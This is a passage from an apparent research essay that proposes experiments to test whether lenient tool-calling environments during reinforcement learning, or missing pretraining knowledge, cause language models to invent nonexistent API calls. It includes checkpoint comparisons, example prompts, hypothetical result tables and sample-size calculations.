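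A simulator might teach habits that fail on real services, and GTM's search experiment comes closest to testing this. Ren and colleagues trained one agent on simulated search results and another on a real search service, then tested both on the real one. Their best scores were almost equal, at 0.418 and 0.424. When the retrieval tool was unlike any GTM had learned to imitate, an agent trained only on simulation reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse and gave a final score of 0.41, about the same as training on the real tool throughout.

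These scores measure the quality of the agent's answers, so an agent could have made many invalid calls and still scored well by retrying. The simulated and real tools also differed in more than error handling, because GTM received the correct answer to each question and based its search results on it. None of these papers trains the same model in strict and lenient versions of one environment and then counts its invalid calls on real services.

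## An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could answer part of the question without training anything, by running the same test on checkpoints that several groups have released after each stage of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such checkpoints for OLMo 2 in four sizes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Most of these series run from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO, as Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*. If invented APIs became more common after reinforcement learning in both orders, the increase couldn't be due to reinforcement learning coming last.

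OLMo 3 also has a branch called RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so a change on this branch can't come from SFT. There are separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, plus one for a mixture.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used these checkpoints to study a simpler error. Each prompt contained a list of names paired with tasks, then distracting text, then a question about which task belonged to one of the names. The answer was in the prompt, as it is with a tool list. They compared only the model's scores for the possible tasks, so a base model couldn't fail by answering in the wrong format.

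OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 trials as a base model and 58 after SFT. The later stages barely changed the number of failures, which was 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. On the OLMo 3 code branch, accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

This method shows when a behaviour changed but not which part of the stage changed it, because SFT brings new data, a new format and a new objective at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha call their comparisons observational. The decline on the code branch comes from a single training run with 300 trials per checkpoint, and it is only about twice its standard error if the trials were independent. The files released with the paper don't include the raw results for either comparison.

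Even a clear change on one branch is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent harmful requests to twelve OLMo 3 7B checkpoints. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in one test set. Among the RL-Zero versions, all trained from that base model, the rate ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general chat.

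Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this for invented APIs. In the closest result, from *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), the average number of classes and functions that were not in the reference answer fell from 21.6 per output after SFT to 18.6 after GRPO. This count includes real functions that the reference answer didn't use, so it doesn't measure the rate of invention. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared factual errors in finished models with and without "large-scale RL training", but some models in the RL group had only been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers.

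### Comparing the stages step by step

Researchers would start the comparison by counting how often each API's full name, including the library, occurs in OLMo 3's public training data. Counting the full name avoids CloudAPIBench's problem with shared method names. Tülu 3 wouldn't work for this step because it started from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released.

Researchers need to count an API's appearances separately in the pretraining, mid-training and SFT data, because a model can learn it at any of these stages. According to *Olmo 3*, the SFT data includes about 200,000 simulated agent runs with 42,600 different functions. If the model calls a tool that isn't in its prompt, researchers can search these runs for the tool's name. With gpt-oss, outsiders had to rely on private names to trace the source of such calls.

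Every checkpoint would then get the same tasks. Some would be unfinished programs that require the model to recall a method. Others would list the available tools, sometimes leaving out the one the task needs. The wording of the tasks must not suggest a wrong name. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where a typo in a user's request became the name of a nonexistent tool.

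A base model only continues text, so it needs a few solved examples to show what kind of answer to give. A prompt for a recall task might look like this:

```python
# os: delete a file
os.remove(path)

# ledgerkit: close the current period
# method unknown

# boto3 S3 client: list the objects in a bucket
```

The second example uses a made-up library to show that the model may abstain. The prompt stops before the answer begins because, if it ended with `s3.`, the model would have to write a method name whether or not it knew one.

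The examples can influence the answers in other ways. Laubrock used four fixed sets of labelled examples in his prompts and varied the label of the last example, because models are sensitive to it. In this experiment, half the sets should end with a call and half with an abstention. The examples should also come from libraries that are not in the test.

Post-trained models should get exactly the same prompts as the base model. Laubrock did this for his main comparisons and marked any comparison between a plain prompt and a chat prompt as confounded. Researchers could also test the post-trained models in their usual chat format, which is closer to what users see, but those results can't show how the weights changed.

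Each answer would count as a valid call, an invented API, a real but unsuitable API, an abstention, or something else. Reporting all five counts would show whether a drop in invented APIs came with more valid calls or just more abstentions.

Finally, researchers need to check how the checkpoints are related. The SFT stage of OLMo 3 Instruct started from the SFT version of OLMo 3 Think, so the step from the base model to Instruct's SFT checkpoint includes two rounds of SFT. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 released checkpoints, uses the label "aligned" for DPO in some model families and reinforcement learning in others. That grouping would be misleading in a study of reinforcement learning's effects.

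OLMo 3 Instruct is also limited because its reinforcement learning covered chat, mathematics and code, and the paper lists no tool use at that stage. Its checkpoints can therefore show whether reinforcement learning on other tasks changes how a model calls tools, but not how training in a lenient tool environment affects those calls.

### How format and length can imitate a training effect

SFT can raise the measured rate of invented APIs simply by teaching the model to answer in the right format. Suppose a base model replies to 30 of 100 prompts with something other than a call, and SFT removes those replies without improving the model's knowledge:

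| Checkpoint | Valid calls | Invented APIs | No call | Invented, % of answers | Invented, % of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 43% |
| After SFT | 57 | 43 | 0 | 43% | 43% |

The share of answers with an invented API rises by 13 points, but each call is as likely to be wrong as before. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a chat prompt can make a base model fail at tasks it could do with a simpler prompt, and SFT then appears to have added knowledge. *Olmo 3* reports that simple prompts worked much better than the usual post-training templates when reinforcement learning started from the base model.

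Longer answers contain more calls and therefore more chances to invent one. If each call has a 2% chance of being invented, the chance that an answer contains at least one invented call is 9.6% with five calls and 26.1% with fifteen. The OLMo 3 team found that preference training often makes answers significantly longer, and limited the length difference between preferred and rejected answers to 100 tokens in part of its data.

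*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked wording, formatting and structure across two series of post-training checkpoints. Habits specific to each model appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed some of them. Such changes could affect how many API calls an answer contains, and therefore how many chances the model has to invent one. Tasks that require exactly one call would avoid much of this problem. For longer tasks, researchers should report the number of invented APIs per call as well as per answer.

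A limit on answer length can hide inventions too. If a reasoning model reaches the limit before it writes an API call, it has neither invented an API nor abstained. Latif and colleagues separately report the share of responses that contain a final answer, and a study of invented APIs should do the same.

### A controlled test with fictional APIs

The released checkpoints can't separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of lenient training environments, because nobody varied either one on its own. To vary both in a controlled test, researchers would write a library of fictional functions, include some of them in continued pretraining, and withhold the rest. They would then use reinforcement learning to train some copies of the resulting model in strict environments and others in lenient ones.

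The function names must be hard to guess. For a function that lists unpaid invoices, `list_unpaid`, `get_unpaid` and `fetch_unpaid` are all plausible, so the researchers could pick one at random. A model that had never seen the function would then have no good way to choose between them.

To make sure the withheld functions aren't harder than the others, researchers could divide the library into halves A and B. One model would train on A in continued pretraining and the other would train on B, so every function would be included for one model and withheld from the other. The functions should appear in realistic programs as well as in documentation.

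Both models should start from the same base model, unlike the existing tool experiment, which started from an instruct model. After continued pretraining, both would get the same short round of SFT that used no functions from the library and taught them the format of a tool call. Atmakuru and Goyal used the same sequence of continued pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning in one experiment, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Their models became on average 7.23% less likely to abstain on falsehoods that the training had rewarded.

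Each model would then go through reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once in each environment. Suppose the correct function is `list_unpaid` and the model calls `get_unpaid`. The lenient environment would return the list of invoices anyway. The strict one would return an error and end the attempt, because allowing retries would remove most of the penalty for the wrong call. The prompts, tasks, reward and number of steps would be identical.

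Besides Li and colleagues' PhGPO simulator, at least one other published environment is similar to this lenient one. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) includes instructions for a simulator to return an error if a call has the wrong tags or malformed JSON, and otherwise to generate a reasonable result. The instructions don't mention checking the tool's name against a list.

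The reinforcement learning tasks should not use the functions in the final test, because the model could learn from the strict environment's errors which names are wrong. But they should include other functions the model has never seen, because a model that already knew every function would rarely invent one, and the two environments would behave almost identically.

The final test would run every model against the same strict service and count only the first call. Researchers would also test each model just before reinforcement learning. Without that measurement, a gap between models trained in the two environments could mean either that strict training removed errors or that lenient training added them.

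Two existing experiments show that this kind of comparison is practical. Zhou and colleagues reused another team's starting model, training code and settings, and changed only the examples, such as by adding typos or misleading tool descriptions. The new model recovered better from tool errors that appeared only in the test. This closed about 27% of the gap between its accuracy on clean tasks and its accuracy on tasks with those errors. They measured accuracy rather than invented tools, and did not vary how lenient the environment was.

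Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model in five ways, using the same 20,000 conversations each time and varying a small set of added examples. Adding about 2,000 examples of distinguishing human-written from AI-written news improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages. Training may also affect API invention differently for different kinds of library, so a test should include more than one kind.

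### Working out the two effects

Suppose the final test gives these rates of invented APIs. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Functions | Strict training | Lenient training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in pretraining | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| Unseen | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Difference | 26 points | 27 points | 1 point |

Missing knowledge adds 26 points after strict training and 27 after lenient training, an average of 26.5. Lenient training adds 5 points for seen functions and 6 for unseen ones, an average of 5.5. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of leniency, 6 − 5 = 1 point. In this example, the average effect of missing knowledge is nearly five times that of leniency.

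The size of the interaction depends on how it is measured. In percentage points it is close to zero, but lenient training multiplies the rate by 2.25 for seen functions and by only 1.2 for unseen ones. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results. Percentage points show how many more calls would fail, which is what most developers need to know.

The table can also test whether leniency only makes the model careless, so that a fixed share of otherwise valid calls go wrong. Under strict training, 96% of calls to seen functions contain no invention. Leniency raises the invention rate by 5 points, which means 5.2% of those calls went wrong. If the same share went wrong among the 70% of calls to unseen functions that contain no invention, the rate there would rise by 3.6 points to 33.6%. The rate in the table is 36%, so the remaining 2.4 points would need another explanation,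 such as a greater willingness to guess.

### How many tasks and training runs

The real effect of leniency could be much smaller than 5 points. For a comparison of two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent tasks needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

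| What the test has to detect | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|
| 4% against 9% | about 380 |
| 30% against 36% | about 960 |
| 4% against 6% | about 1,860 |
| An interaction of 1 point in the example above | about 44,000 |

An experiment with 1,860 tasks per arm could detect a 2-point effect of leniency on seen functions but not a 1-point interaction. Using the same tasks in both arms and comparing the results task by task could somewhat reduce the number of tasks needed.

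Tasks that use the same function are not independent, because a model that gets the function's name wrong once will probably do so again. With five tasks per function and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard correction multiplies the number of tasks needed by 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, from 1,860 to 5,580. Using each function only once would be better. The library would then have two halves of 1,860 functions each, about 3,700 in total, which a language model could help to write.

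Testing on more tasks measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the model again. Suppose results from repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one strict run and one lenient run would then have a standard deviation of 2.8 points from this alone, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With five runs in each environment, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.3 points. Five runs for each combination of library half and environment make 20 reinforcement learning runs, which is feasible for small models.

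### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model invents far more unseen functions than seen ones, whichever environment it trained in | Missing knowledge |
| Strict training lowers the rate and lenient training leaves it unchanged | Leniency let an existing error survive |
| Only lenient training raises the rate | Leniency made the error more common |
| Both kinds of training raise the rate while abstention falls | A reward for guessing |
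| The invented names match functions from the reinforcement learning tasks | Tool names from training |

More than one of these results could occur together. For example, a reward for guessing could raise the rate in both environments while leniency raised it further in one. To test the reward directly, researchers would have to add runs in which the model gets some reward for abstaining when it doesn't know the function. Doing this in both environments would double the number of runs.

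If strict and lenient training gave the same results, the researchers would have to check how often the model invented functions during training. If it did so in only 1% of attempts, the two environments would have treated too few attempts differently for the researchers to learn much about the effect of leniency.

A second version of the experiment would test Ronacher's explanation for Claude's edit calls more directly. Claude had the correct schema in its prompt, so this version would include the schema in the prompt during both training and testing, and count undeclared parameters. The strict environment would reject them and the lenient one would drop them. Knowledge from pretraining should make little difference here, so a gap in the counts between the two environments would be much better evidence for his explanation.

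### What only a developer could test

A result in a small open model would show that lenient training can cause invented APIs, but not that it caused Claude's. To investigate that, Anthropic could continue the long coding sessions that triggered the error using checkpoints of Opus 4.8 from before, during and after reinforcement learning, which it presumably has. If the stray fields were already common before reinforcement learning, lenient reinforcement learning could have preserved them but not introduced them.

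Anthropic could also search its recorded training runs for edit calls with undeclared fields. The records would show whether the harness dropped the fields and whether attempts that contained them earned as much reward as similar attempts without them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could check whether its training environments included a tool called `repo_browser.print_tree`.

A developer could go further by restarting reinforcement learning from a late checkpoint in two versions of its own harness, one that drops undeclared fields and one that rejects them. This would take far less compute than repeating the whole training. But if the model had formed the habit much earlier, a short run in the version that rejects them might not remove it, so a small difference between the versions would not rule out the harness as the original cause.
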